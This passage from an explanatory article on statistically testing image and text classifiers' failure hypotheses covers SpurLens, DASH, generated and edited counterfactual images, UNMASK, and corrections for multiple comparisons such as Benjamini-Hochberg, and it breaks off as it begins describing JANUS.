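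Some retrieved photographs may have been in the classifier's training data, where it probably makes fewer errors. This can create a false lift if the overlap is uneven. Suppose the classifier misses 8% of new umbrella photographs, open or closed, but only 1% of those it trained on. If 30% of the retrieved open umbrellas and 5% of the closed ones were in the training data, the failure rates will be 5.9% and 7.65%. A developer who has the training images can search them for copies of the test photographs and remove those from the test. People outside the company that trained a model often can't do this, and *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* notes that developers of image generators have become cautious about disclosing their training data. In that case, photographs taken after the model was trained are the safest choice.

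### SpurLens: comparing the two ends of a ranking

Newer loops automate more of the work, but they choose their comparison images in very different ways. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) looked for surroundings that help a model recognise an object. They tested multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, but the design would also work for a classifier. GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear near the object, such as a road near a fire hydrant, and further prompts remove unsuitable ones. An object detector then scores every image of a hydrant by how confidently it finds a road. SpurLens compares the model's accuracy on the 50 or 100 highest-scoring images with its accuracy on the same number of lowest-scoring ones.

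Both groups show the same type of object, so differences in difficulty between classes can't produce the gap. SpurLens uses the same design on images without hydrants to test whether a road makes a model report one. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, these images come from the same broad category as the object.

Using images from the two ends of the ranking makes slice membership clearer, but it exaggerates the difference between ordinary images with and without a road. Hosseini and colleagues found that the difference shrank as they included more images and levelled off at around 60 per group.

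A bigger problem is that SpurLens reports only the largest gap among all the suggestions for an object. To see how large a gap chance could produce, Hosseini and colleagues ranked the images at random 16 times, took the largest gap, and averaged the results over many repetitions:

| Model and images | Largest gap found by SpurLens | Largest gap from 16 random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, HardImageNet | 5.9 points | 5.3 points |
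| GPT-4o-mini, HardImageNet | 12.6 points | 9.1 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, COCO | 20.4 points | 10.6 points |

The first result is barely larger than chance would produce. The last is much larger, but the true effect is probably smaller than 20.4 points. A developer can apply the fresh-sample remedy here too, by picking the strongest suggestion on one half of the images and measuring its gap on the other half.

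### DASH: collecting failures without a comparison group

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searches ReLAION-5B for images that cause a model to report an object that isn't there. For each of 380 objects, a language model writes 50 descriptions of misleading scenes. One version of DASH uses these descriptions as search queries. Another generates images from them, optimises the images to cause the error, and uses the images as queries. Each query retrieves 20 photographs. DASH keeps a photograph if the model reports the object and an object detector finds no sign of it. It then removes near-duplicates, retrieves 50 neighbours of each photograph it kept, and groups the neighbours that cause the same error.

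The search produced more than 19,000 groups with over 950,000 images for three models. In one group, a model labeled photographs of beads as leopards, possibly because people sell spotted "leopard beads". The search puts only failures in each group and there is no comparison group, so a group's size can't show how often the model makes this mistake on photographs of beads.

Some failures also depended on the exact question. When Augustin and colleagues asked about the same images in 11 other ways, the three models still gave the wrong answer 72% to 82% of the time on average. Other apparent failures were errors by the detector, which had missed a real object. In a check of ten images for each of the 380 objects, 5.2% of the images contained the object and 7.8% were unclear. The detector's misses accumulate among the apparent failures because a model that correctly reports a missed object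 is counted as wrong.

Augustin and colleagues also built a benchmark from 1,341 of the images, which people had checked, and about as many images that do contain the object. These extra images stop a model from scoring well by always answering "no", but they don't provide a baseline failure rate. A baseline for the beads would require photographs of other things, also without leopards.

The first stage of DASH contains something close to a fresh sample. When the query is text, the 20 photographs it retrieves don't depend on the model's answers, so the share the model gets wrong is an estimate of the failure rate for that description. The estimate is very rough, because 5 failures in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 49%. A developer could use these rates to choose the most promising descriptions, then retrieve a few hundred new photographs for each and label them all.

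## Testing on generated and edited examples

Some descriptions, such as a large banana in an abandoned building, match no photographs even among billions. An image generator can produce hundreds of such pictures within an hour, and a language model can write texts to fit a description. A developer can use these tools to generate new examples and measure the classifier's failure rate on the generator's output. A developer can also use them to change one feature of an existing example while keeping its true label, which shows whether the classifier responds to that feature.

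### Generating a group or editing an example

The first design estimates

P_G(error | description) − P_G(error | class name alone),

where G means that the examples come from a particular generator. The self-reflective agent mentioned earlier also tests its hypotheses on generated images. The result is a lift among that generator's images. If the generator draws umbrellas more clearly than customers photograph them, both failure rates will be too low, and the lift may be wrong as well.

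In the second design, the developer might take 200 photographs of open umbrellas and have an image editor close each umbrella. Each edited photograph is called a counterfactual. Both photographs in a pair show the same street in the same light, so poor lighting can't explain a difference between the open and closed groups, as it could with separate photographs.

Suppose the classifier misses 16 of the originals and 40 of the edited versions, the same failure rates as in the earlier umbrella experiment. It misses 10 umbrellas both times, 30 only when closed and 6 only when open. McNemar's test uses only the 36 pairs in which the result changed. If closing the umbrella made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to be missed only when closed or only when open, and the probability of at least 30 being missed only when closed would be about 0.00003. With separate photographs,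 the p-value was about 0.0003.

The edited pairs don't show how often the classifier fails on customers' photographs, though. Most closed umbrellas hang on hooks or lie in cars, but an editor that closes an open umbrella may leave someone holding it overhead in the rain.

*LANCE* (2023) is an early example of testing on edited images. It captions a real test image, has a language model change the caption, and edits the image to match the new caption.

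### Flies on flowers

Wiles and colleagues used the generating design both to find hypotheses and to test them. Their classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and their images came from Imagen, a text-to-image model. For flies, the procedure was as follows:

1. Generate images from a baseline prompt, "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)." An image counts as a failure only if the classifier's top three labels include neither the right label nor a close relative of it. This gives the baseline failure rate.
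2. Sort the failures by the wrong label, group similar images if there are many, and have a captioning model describe them in short sentences. One caption mentioned a blurred green background, a fly in focus, and "it is on a yellow flower".
3. Treat each caption as a failure hypothesis. Generate new images from it and compare their failure rate with the baseline.
4. Shorten the caption. Test each sentence separately with the baseline prompt, then drop adjectives from the most promising one. Here "it is on a yellow flower" became "it is on a flower".

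The new images in step 3 serve as the fresh sample that a fair test needs.

Wiles and colleagues picked three classes at random and, for each, chose one wrong label to study:

| Class and added sentence | Failure rate, baseline → with sentence | Specific confusion, baseline → with sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fly, "it is on a flower" | 0.48% → 4.11% | Bee: 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish, "it is in a net" | 0.93% → 6.31% | Chainlink fence: 0.00047% → 1.73% |
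| Persian cat, "the background is green" | 0.11% → 0.64% | Snow leopard: 0.00022% → 0.0032% |

The flower makes the classifier about 500 times as likely to mistake a fly for a bee, but that mistake accounts for only about a fifth of the extra failures on flowers. "The classifier errs more often on flies on flowers" is therefore a better summary of the first row than "the classifier mistakes flies on flowers for bees".

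The search can only find conditions that the baseline prompt sometimes produces. Persian cats in snow rarely appeared, so the loop found green backgrounds instead. When Wiles and colleagues wrote their own prompt with snow, the failure rate was 8.15%, compared with 0.64% for green backgrounds. A proposer that uses general knowledge could have suggested snow immediately.

### Sampling until twenty errors appear

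At each step, Wiles and colleagues generated images until the classifier had made the specific mistake 20 times. Stopping at a fixed number of errors is valid if the analysis accounts for the rule, unlike stopping when a result becomes significant. If the twentieth error comes at image *N*, the estimated error rate is about 20/*N*, with a standard error of about 22% of that rate (1/√20), however rare the mistake is. The ratio of 500 for bees therefore has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 265 to 930.

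The drawback is the number of images required, about 20/*p* for a mistake with probability *p*. The fly comparison took 1.4 million baseline images but only 2,800 with the flower. For Persian cats, the numbers were 9.1 million and 625,000. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a speed of about 1,000 images an hour with a different generator. At that speed, generating the baseline images would take 58 days for flies and more than a year for Persian cats.

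Most of this effort goes into measuring the baseline precisely, which a test of the hypothesis doesn't require. Suppose a developer generates 2,800 images with each prompt and finds 20 bee mistakes with the flower and none without it. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about one in a million. The 1.4 million images are needed only to estimate how many times more common the mistake is. Counting all failures instead of one specific confusion also takes far fewer images. Finding 20 failures of any kind takes about 4,200 images without the flower and 490 with it.

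Because the loop picks the captions with the highest failure rates, those rates also need to be measured again. Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly and crayfish experiments ten times with new images. The same mistakes occurred in 0.58% and 2.09% of images with the added sentence and in essentially none without it. These two effects were clearly not due to chance, but they were the strongest of the three.

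### Checking on other generators and real photographs

A failure might depend on how one generator draws things, so Wiles and colleagues made 30 images per prompt with each of two other generators. With DALL·E 2, the classifier labelled no flies as bees at baseline and nine as bees on flowers, a difference chance would produce about once in a thousand tries. Total failures on flies rose only from 12 to 16, a difference chance could easily produce. With Stable Diffusion, failures on crayfish rose from 4 to 16, but failures on flies rose only from 1 to 2. The bee mistake appeared with a second generator, but these small samples don't clearly show that flowers raise the total failure rate on flies.

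They also searched Google for 30 photographs per description. Bee mistakes rose from zero to two and fence mistakes from zero to four. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but the one-sided p-values are about 0.25 for bees and 0.06 for fences.

A larger check tested five classifiers on 36 more pairs of a class and a wrong label, using the first 100 Google results for each prompt. The failures appeared in real photographs for only six pairs. For example, the classifiers took 10.3% of flying robins for hummingbirds, compared with 1.1% of robins in general. For the other 30 pairs, the specific mistake never occurred with either prompt. Wiles and colleagues suggest there were too few photographs, which is plausible for mistakes that occur less than 1% of the time. But on generated images, the classifier had taken 75% of white envelopes with a red dot for ping-pong balls, and 42% of white,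 fluffy feather boas for Maltese dogs. At those rates, a hundred matching photographs would almost certainly have shown the mistakes. Either the Google results didn't match the descriptions, which nobody checked, or these failures depended on the generator.

The baseline failure rates also differ greatly. The classifier failed on 8% of flies in ImageNet's test set but only 0.48% of generated ones, probably because Imagen produces clear, typical images of flies. A developer shouldn't report either rate from generated images as a forecast of how often the classifier will fail for users.

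Generated images can also be used to check hypotheses that came from real data. In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) had a model tag each photograph with words such as "black" or "branch", then searched for combinations of tags with low accuracy. On one dataset of animals they found 132 combinations, and on unseen photographs 86% of these were still at least 25 points below the class average in accuracy. They then trained an image generator further on the same dataset so that its images would look similar. For each class, they had ChatGPT turn two hard and two easy combinations into captions, and generated 50 images per caption. The classifier did better on images from the easy combinations than on those from the hard ones.

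The easy groups were those with 100% accuracy on real photographs, so this comparison exaggerates the gap between a hard group and the class as a whole. The captions also added meaning that the tags didn't have. The tags "black" and "branch" became "a photo of a black ape on a tree branch", but Rezaei and colleagues note that a colour tag may come from the background. The tag "sky" became "a photo of an ape in the sky", although the photographs with that tag presumably showed apes on the ground.

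### Why a correlation in the data isn't enough

Suppose umbrellas often appear on wet pavement in a company's photographs. A classifier that uses only the canopy will still output "umbrella" more often when the pavement is wet, because more of those photographs contain umbrellas. The classifier doesn't use the correlation with wet pavement, so removing that correlation from the data would not change the classifier's errors.

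One way to test whether a classifier relies on wet pavement to recognize umbrellas is to show it photographs of walking sticks on wet pavement. If it labels these "umbrella" unusually often, it may be relying on the pavement. But these photographs may also be darker, which could cause the same error. A stronger test is to edit each photograph so the pavement looks dry and see whether the label changes.

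### UNMASK: from rules to verified edits

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated this sequence for text classifiers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier research had found that classifiers trained on this task use shortcuts. For example, they tend to answer "contradiction" when the second sentence contains a negation.

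GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposed patterns that might reveal the label. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. This produced 625 rules, and merging those with similar descriptions left 395. A second model then checked the code on real examples, and GPT-4o repaired faulty rules, after which 301 remained. Merging rules that had similar descriptions and applied to largely the same texts left 172.

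Ravuru and Srivastava next looked for correlations between the rules and the labels. They ran Fisher's exact test on 70% of the examples for every combination of a rule and one of the three labels, 516 tests in all, and used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to hold the false discovery rate at 5%. They repeated the test for the significant combinations on the other 30%. They then filtered for strength and redundancy to reduce the list to the ten best rules.

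Withholding the labels helps keep these tests fair because GPT-4o couldn't see directly which patterns went with which label, but a language model can often infer the label from the sentences. GPT-4o's training data may also have included descriptions of the known shortcuts in this famous dataset, so finding them again is only moderate evidence that the method would find unknown ones.

The reliance screen came next. For the negation rule, it tests whether the classifier answers "contradiction" more often on non-contradictory pairs that contain a negation than on a control group without one. Every such answer is an error, so this is close to an ordinary test of a failure hypothesis. All ten rules passed for both classifiers in the study, BERT and RoBERTa.

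For the last step, GPT-4o edited texts to remove a pattern without changing the label. Running the rule on the new text confirmed that the pattern was gone. A different language model then labeled the new text without being given the intended label, and the edit counted only if the two labels matched. In one example, the first sentence says that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the second contradicts it using the words "neither" and "no one". The edited second sentence says that they "cannot" take it because the style is "unknown", which still contradicts the first.

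For each accepted edit, the method calculates

Δ = P(suspect label | edited text) − P(suspect label | original text),

using the classifier's own probabilities. A paired t-test then divides the average Δ by its standard error. A rule passes if the average drop is more than 3 percentage points and the p-value is below 0.01.

### What the edits found

Nine of the ten rules passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the results were the same in three training runs of each model. Removing word overlap between the two sentences lowered BERT's probability of "implies" by 15 points, and removing negations lowered its probability of "contradiction" by 8 points. Three patterns linked to contradictions affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both models had the same correlations in their training data. The language-model calls cost $9.54.

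A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept their label and 98 had removed the pattern. On sentence pairs, five of 50 edits had softened the meaning, for instance from "never" to "rarely". Such changes could create a false effect. If a tenth of the edits changed the label and BERT's probability fell by 60 points on each of them, the average would drop by 6 points, twice the required minimum. But RoBERTa received the same edited texts, and a change in meaning should have affected it too. Changed labels therefore probably don't explain the three patterns that affected only BERT, though they could account for part of the effect of the other six.

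In the temple example, the rule wrongly counted the negation as removed because its list of negation words doesn't include "cannot". If it misjudged many edits this way, the true effect of negation is probably larger than 8 points. However, when several patterns occurred in the same text, GPT-4o removed them together, so part of a measured effect may come from another pattern.

The one rule that failed for both classifiers looked for words like "always" in the first sentence and "never" in the second, and it had the strongest correlation with contradiction of all ten. Ravuru and Srivastava consider the result consistent with the classifiers not using the rule, but the average drop for BERT was 7.4 points, almost the same as for negation. The negation test had 421 edited texts, while this one had 27. They give its power as 0.34, which matches a threshold of 0.05, but at the threshold of 0.01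 that they used, it would be about 0.15. At least for BERT, whether the classifier uses this rule is undecided, and settling the question would take about 120 edited texts.

On film reviews, the method found many words that correlate with positive or negative labels, such as "superb" and "terrible". It had enough examples to test 13 of the 20 best rules on two datasets, and none passed. The average changes in probability were below one point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words express the label itself. An edit has to keep a negative review negative, so plenty of other negative wording usually remains. The method therefore doesn't confirm every strong correlation, but the classifier may still rely on the word "terrible". Their explanation fits poorly with their results for toxic comments, where removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, about 67 points, although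 insults are part of what makes a comment toxic.

### When the requested feature is missing

Generated images don't always match the prompt. Images without the requested feature shrink the measured lift, just as a membership judge's random mistakes do. If a quarter of the images requested as closed umbrellas show open ones, a lift of 12 points will look like 9. This problem can be detected when the judge rejects many of the images.

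Xu and colleagues built such a check into SafeFix, which edits training photographs to repair a classifier. One task was to decide whether a person is wearing lipstick. An image model gives the person red hair, for instance, while following the outlines of the original photograph. A vision-language model then checks whether the new feature is present and whether the original label still holds. SafeFix keeps only the images that pass every check, which was about 70% to 80% of them. The filter was more than 90% accurate for most features, such as hair colour and skin tone, but one of the two filter models was only about 80% accurate for emotions.

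The filter raised overall accuracy after retraining by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Filtering matters more for testing, but it can also introduce bias. Suppose the filter rejects half of the images that the classifier gets wrong, because they are hard to recognise, and a tenth of those it gets right. Failure rates of 20% and 8% then become 12.2% and 4.6%, and the lift falls from 12 points to 7.6. The developer should apply the same label check to both groups, report how many images it removed from each, and have a person look at some of the rejected ones.

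### When the true label changes

A generator may also leave out or replace the main object. When Wiles and colleagues requested a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, one image showed the lemon but no saltshaker. In a check of 2,000 images from 200 classes, 3.95% showed the wrong object, and 1.45% showed something from a different family. Both figures are higher than the 0.48% failure rate for flies, so a few wrong images could distort a result that small.

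Photographs of flowers on the web often include bees, so Imagen may have drawn bees in some of the images meant to show flies on flowers. If it did so in 0.72% of them, even a perfect classifier would produce the published result. Wiles and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more accurate classifiers, which answered "bee" for only 0.023% and 0.0027% of flies on flowers. These classifiers would probably have recognised real bees, so most of ResNet-50's "bee" answers must have been genuine mistakes.

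A more direct control is to have a person look at the misclassified images. With 20 mistakes, this takes a few minutes. The person should see them mixed with correctly classified images, again without the classifier's answers.

### When other features change too

Generated images can contain features that the prompt didn't request. About one crayfish in 10,000 is blue in nature, but Wiles and colleagues counted nine blue ones in 100 generated images. If a classifier failed on half of all blue crayfish and 1% of the others, its failure rate would be 5.4% on the generated images and 1.0% in nature. A developer can look for such features in both groups, then compare the groups again without the affected images.

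Edits have the same problem on a smaller scale. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had GPT-4o change the sentiment of texts and found that it nearly always corrected typos as well. A comparison of the original with the edited version then measures the effect of both changes. Their solution is to edit twice. They change the feature, change it back, and compare the two edited versions with each other:

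effect = score(feature removed, then restored) − score(feature removed).

Both versions have now lost their typos, so the typos no longer affect the comparison.

Reber and colleagues developed this method for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, but it works much the same way for classifiers. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of closed umbrellas in the original photographs, 85% after an image editor opens them and 75% after it closes them again. Comparing the originals with the first edit suggests that closed umbrellas are 5 points easier to recognise than open ones, but comparing the two edited versions shows that they are 10 points harder. The original and twice-edited photographs should look the same, so the drop from 90% to 75% also shows that the editing itself lowers accuracy.

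The method assumes that the side effects of editing do not depend on the direction of the edit, and that they add to the score in the same way whether or not the feature is present. The first assumption fails if closing an umbrella blurs the picture more than opening one does. The second is doubtful for a classifier's probabilities, because a little blur may lower the probability by 15 percentage points on a difficult image and not at all on an easy one. It may hold better for the raw scores that the classifier converts into probabilities.

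For images, a developer can also measure where the edit changed the picture. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check that finds the region the edit should affect, aligns the two images, and requires enough change inside the region and little outside it. This catches an editor that closes the umbrella but also repaints the sky. It won't catch unintended changes inside the region, such as a new colour for the canopy.

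### When the classifier reacts to the synthetic style

Generated images can contain traces that people don't notice but a program can detect. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) reports that a detector set to flag about 5% of real chest X-rays flagged all 1,000 images from one generated collection and about 94% of those from another. A classifier could react to the same traces.

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes a classifier deliberately trained on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones. It did well on synthetic images and badly on real ones, so testing it on synthetic images alone could not have revealed the problem. This is an extreme case, and nobody would train a product this way. Among ordinary classifiers in the same study, those that made more errors on synthetic images also tended to make more on real ones.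 Synthetic tests therefore seem better for ranking classifiers than for measuring their failure rates.

The first control is to use the same generator and settings for both groups, so that real open umbrellas aren't compared with synthetic closed ones. This removes the effect of style only if it is equally strong in both groups. An unusual prompt may produce stranger images than a common one, which would create a lift by itself. Repeating the test with a second generator can help reveal this, because the lift may shrink or disappear when the style changes.

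The best control is a small set of real photographs from both groups. If the lift is 20 points on generated images and close to zero on 200 real photographs per group, the developer should not report the hypothesis as a weakness on real photographs. This control is needed even if real and generated images give similar results across a whole dataset. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) compares a disease classifier's results on 16,761 real images and the same number of synthetic images representing a similar mix of patients. Recall differed by less than 1%, while precision and two related measures differed by 1.8 to 3.5 points. The match between synthetic and real results also depended on the size of the patient group, and a failure hypothesis usually concerns a small group.

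## Correcting for many hypotheses tested at once

Each failure hypothesis gets a p-value, so if the proposer writes 60 hypotheses, the developer has 60 p-values to judge together. Several standard rules for doing this apply when the developer fixed the list of hypotheses before testing. The rules differ in the kind of error they limit and in how much dependence they allow between tests.

### Three rules and ten p-values

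Suppose a developer tests ten hypotheses and wants to limit the error rate to 0.10. The p-values, from smallest to largest, are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030, 0.055, 0.20, 0.41, 0.62 and 0.88.

The Bonferroni correction, which the umbrella result had to pass earlier, keeps every hypothesis with

p ≤ α/m,

where m is the number of hypotheses. Here the cut-off is 0.01, and two hypotheses pass. Each hypothesis with no lift has a probability of at most α/m of passing, and there are at most m of them, so the probability of one or more false findings is at most α. This holds however the tests depend on one another.

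Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead, and gave a rule for doing so. In the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure, the developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which

p(i) ≤ (i/m) × q,

where q is the chosen limit on the FDR. The developer then keeps the hypotheses ranked 1 to i. In the Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY) procedure, the developer first divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten hypotheses. These are the cut-offs for the seven smallest p-values:

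| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | BH | BY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0137 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0171 |
| 6 | 0.055 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.0205 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.0239 |

BH keeps six hypotheses, because 0.055 is below 0.06 and no later p-value meets its cut-off. BY keeps two.

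BH keeps a finding with a p-value of 0.055, which would fail a single test at 0.05, because BH limits the expected share of false findings in the whole list. If the developer keeps everything with a p-value up to t, the expected number of false findings is at most m × t. With t = 0.055, this limit is 0.55 false findings among six, or about 9%. With t = 0.20, it is 2 among seven, or 29%. BH uses the largest threshold that keeps this estimated share within q. The finding at 0.055 is still much less certain than the one at 0.001.

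In Benjamini and Hochberg's example, a trial compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. At a level of 0.05, Bonferroni kept three differences, and BH kept those three and a fourth, lower mortality.

The choice of rule matters more in longer lists. Take the earlier family of 60 hypotheses, 50 with no lift and 10 real ones that each have 80% power at 0.05. If the tests are independent, the average results are roughly:

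| Rule | Real slices found | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, 0.05 | 8 | 2.5 |
| BH, 0.10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Bonferroni, 0.10 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| BY, 0.10 | 3.5 | 0.1 |

BH removes most of the false findings but misses two of the eight real ones. BY does slightly worse than Bonferroni here because, with 60 hypotheses, its cut-offs are stricter for the first four ranks and looser only from the fifth.

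### Overlapping slices

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it to a form of positive dependence in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (2001). Roughly, the condition is that a low p-value for a hypothesis with no lift must not make other low p-values less likely. One-sided tests with normally distributed statistics meet it if none of the correlations are negative. The BY procedure controls the false discovery rate even when the condition fails.

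Slices from the same class often overlap. If the developer compares each slice with the rest of its class, the chance variation in two lifts has the same correlation as the two sets of membership labels. "Umbrellas indoors" and "umbrellas in a hallway" share many photographs, so their lifts tend to rise and fall together. Slices with no photographs in common have a negative correlation, because errors in one count towards the other's baseline. This correlation is only −0.11 if each slice covers a tenth of the class, but it is −1 for "open umbrellas" and "closed umbrellas", so only one of those should be on the list. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a cleaner design that compares separate groups with a known reference value, but a proposer's hypotheses rarely divide the data into separate groups.

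BH also tends to keep the FDR below the chosen limit when its condition is mildly violated. Two-sided tests don't meet the condition, but *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) reports simulations with 200 correlated tests in which the actual FDR stayed below the limit. BH is therefore a sensible default for a fixed list of failure hypotheses.

A developer who expects strong negative dependence can now use a less conservative procedure than BY. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) describes a "closed" version of BY that is valid under any dependence and never keeps fewer hypotheses than the original. It keeps five of the ten hypotheses above. Goeman's closed version of BH never keeps fewer than BH, though here it keeps the same six. A related rule, eBH, works with e-values under any dependence.

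### What belongs to the family

All these rules need the number of hypotheses, m, and Benjamini and Hochberg assume that the m hypotheses are known in advance. In a real loop, the developer drops some along the way, for example because they are duplicates, cannot be judged from a photograph, or describe slices with too few images. Hypotheses need not count toward m if the developer drops them without seeing any test outcomes.

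The general condition for safe filtering comes from research on gene activity, where a study may test thousands of genes. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* explains that a filter is harmless if, when the null hypothesis is true, the test statistic doesn't depend on the quantity used for filtering. DESeq2 filters on a gene's average count across the samples. For a classifier, the counterpart is the total number of errors in the slice and comparison group combined. If that total is only two, Fisher's test can rarely give a small p-value, and the developer can drop the hypothesis. The remaining p-values stay valid because Fisher's test treats the total as fixed. Dropping a hypothesis because there were few errors *in the slice* would violate the condition, since that number is the test statistic.

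Suppose none of 60 hypotheses has a real lift. The developer measures all the lifts, discards the 40 smallest, and applies BH at 0.10 to the other 20. If the groups are the same size and the tests are independent, the remaining p-values lie between 0 and about one third instead of between 0 and 1. The chance of at least one false finding rises from 10% to 30%.

*Filtering, FDR and power* describes a published study that discarded genes with small differences before correcting for multiple tests. This increased its findings from 22 to 65 at the same stated FDR of 5%. When the researchers checked 33 of the 65 by another method, they confirmed 26. The paper puts the actual FDR between 11% and 20%.

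A developer can select hypotheses on the exploration set and test only those on the confirmation set. The error limit then applies only to the shorter list, as it did for D5's 21 checked discoveries. But every variant tested on the confirmation set counts, so a developer who tries three comparison groups for each of 60 hypotheses and reports the best result for each has a family of 180 tests. BH requires all the p-values at once, so a list that grows during testing needs other methods.

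Treating all of a classifier's hypotheses as one family avoids the excess false findings that can result from treating each class as its own family. Benjamini and Yekutieli remark that controlling the FDR within each family also controls it across the combined findings, but only if the families are large and don't consist entirely of hypotheses with no lift. Families for single classes often fail both conditions. Suppose a developer tests three hypotheses in each of 20 classes, applying BH at 0.10 to each class separately. If 18 classes have no weaknesses, they will produce about 1.8 false findings on average. If all six hypotheses in the other two classes are real and pass, almost a quarter of the reported findings will be false.

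### One pattern in ten wordings

Paraphrases can hide false findings even when the FDR is under control. Suppose a list contains one real pattern, which always gets a tiny p-value, and 40 hypotheses with no lift. With BH at 0.10 and independent tests, the report will contain the real pattern and about 0.2 false findings on average.

Now suppose the proposer worded the real pattern in ten ways. All ten pass, and each one loosens the cut-off for the hypotheses ranked after it, so the average number of false findings rises to about one. A report with ten true statements and one false one still has an FDR within the chosen limit. But the ten true statements all describe the same weakness, so the report contains only two distinct patterns, and one of them is false.

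Merging the paraphrases after testing therefore breaks BH's promise. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, give an example in which removing redundant findings doubles the false share from one in six to one in three. Their remedy, Focused BH, counts only the findings that remain after merging. The developer chooses the largest threshold t, from the observed p-values, for which

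m × t / (findings left after merging) ≤ q.

Suppose the four smallest of the ten p-values above belong to wordings of the closed-umbrella hypothesis. If those four count as one finding, BH's six findings at t = 0.055 become three, and 10 × 0.055 / 3 is 0.18, which is too high. The largest threshold that works is 0.004, which leaves one finding.

Katsevich and colleagues proved that this controls the FDR if the merging rule is set in advance, the p-values have the positive dependence described above, and smaller p-values never leave fewer findings after merging. Merging before the test is simpler and also reduces m. Bonferroni doesn't have the problem, because shortening a list of findings can't add a false one.

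### Shuffling the errors

Bonferroni divides by 60 whether the hypotheses describe 60 separate slices or 60 versions of the same one. A permutation test can account for the overlap. As in the test for the slope rule, the developer shuffles the error marks within each class but leaves the slice labels in place, so a photograph in both "closed" and "compact" stays in both. After each shuffle, the developer recalculates every lift and records the largest. To get a hypothesis's adjusted p-value, the developer uses the earlier permutation formula but counts the shuffles whose *largest* lift is at least as large as that hypothesis's real lift.

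This is the max-T rule, where T stands for the test statistic. The developer keeps hypotheses with an adjusted p-value of at most α, which limits the family-wise error rate. If all 60 hypotheses described the same slice, they would have the same lift in every shuffle, and the correction would not change their p-values.

Raw lifts are a poor test statistic when slices differ greatly in size. With a 10% failure rate, the typical chance variation is 9.5 points in a slice of 10 photographs and 1.5 points in a slice of 400, so the largest lift in most shuffles will come from a small slice. A lift of 8 points in the large slice could therefore fail the test, even though it is more than five times the typical chance variation for a slice that size. The developer should divide each lift by its standard error before looking for the largest.

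### SubROC: a search followed by BY

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) shows how a holdout set keeps the family of hypotheses small. The tool looks for groups, such as "women from rural areas", in which a binary classifier does unusually badly. One of its measures is the ROC AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

Each dataset is split into four equal parts, for training, search, significance testing and final evaluation. The search considers every combination of up to four conditions and returns the 100 groups on which the model performs worst. The correction only has to cover these 100 groups, because the search never uses the significance-testing part. For each group, the tool draws 1,000 random subsets of that part with the same size and label balance as the group. The p-value is the share of these subsets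 on which the model performs at least as badly as on the group. The tool then applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY) procedure at a false discovery rate of 0.05, which remains valid when groups overlap heavily, as these do.

On the largest dataset, with almost 200,000 people, 99 of the 100 groups passed when the measure was the ROC AUC. On a dataset of 45,000 bank customers, 22 passed. On one with 690 credit applications, the search returned only 41 groups, and none passed. A simpler search ignored group size. Its top five groups averaged fewer than 30 people, and only one of the 15 from these three datasets passed.

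Many of the surviving groups describe the same people. Among the top five groups on another census dataset, the average overlap between pairs was 0.61 (members of both groups divided by members of either). When Siegl and colleagues planted one weakness in that dataset, the tool returned it as two nearly identical groups. The 99 groups that passed therefore probably represent far fewer than 99 separate weaknesses.

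The tool also computes p-values without adding one to the counts, a flaw that a developer can easily avoid. A group that beats all 1,000 random subsets therefore gets a p-value of zero, which passes any correction. With the usual formula, which adds one, the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.001. BY's cut-off for 100 hypotheses reaches that level only at rank 11, so either at least 11 groups would pass or none would. Two groups passed on the bank data under a different measure, so both must have had a p-value of zero. With the usual formula, the tool would need about 10,400 random subsets for a single group to be able to pass.

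### JANUS: comparing real properties with decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) replaces p-values with fake hypotheses. The paper tests its method, JANUS, on a question-answering language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. But JANUS needs only a record of which examples the model got wrong, so it works the same way for a classifier.

The developer starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as "the question is long", and divides the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. JANUS then works as follows:

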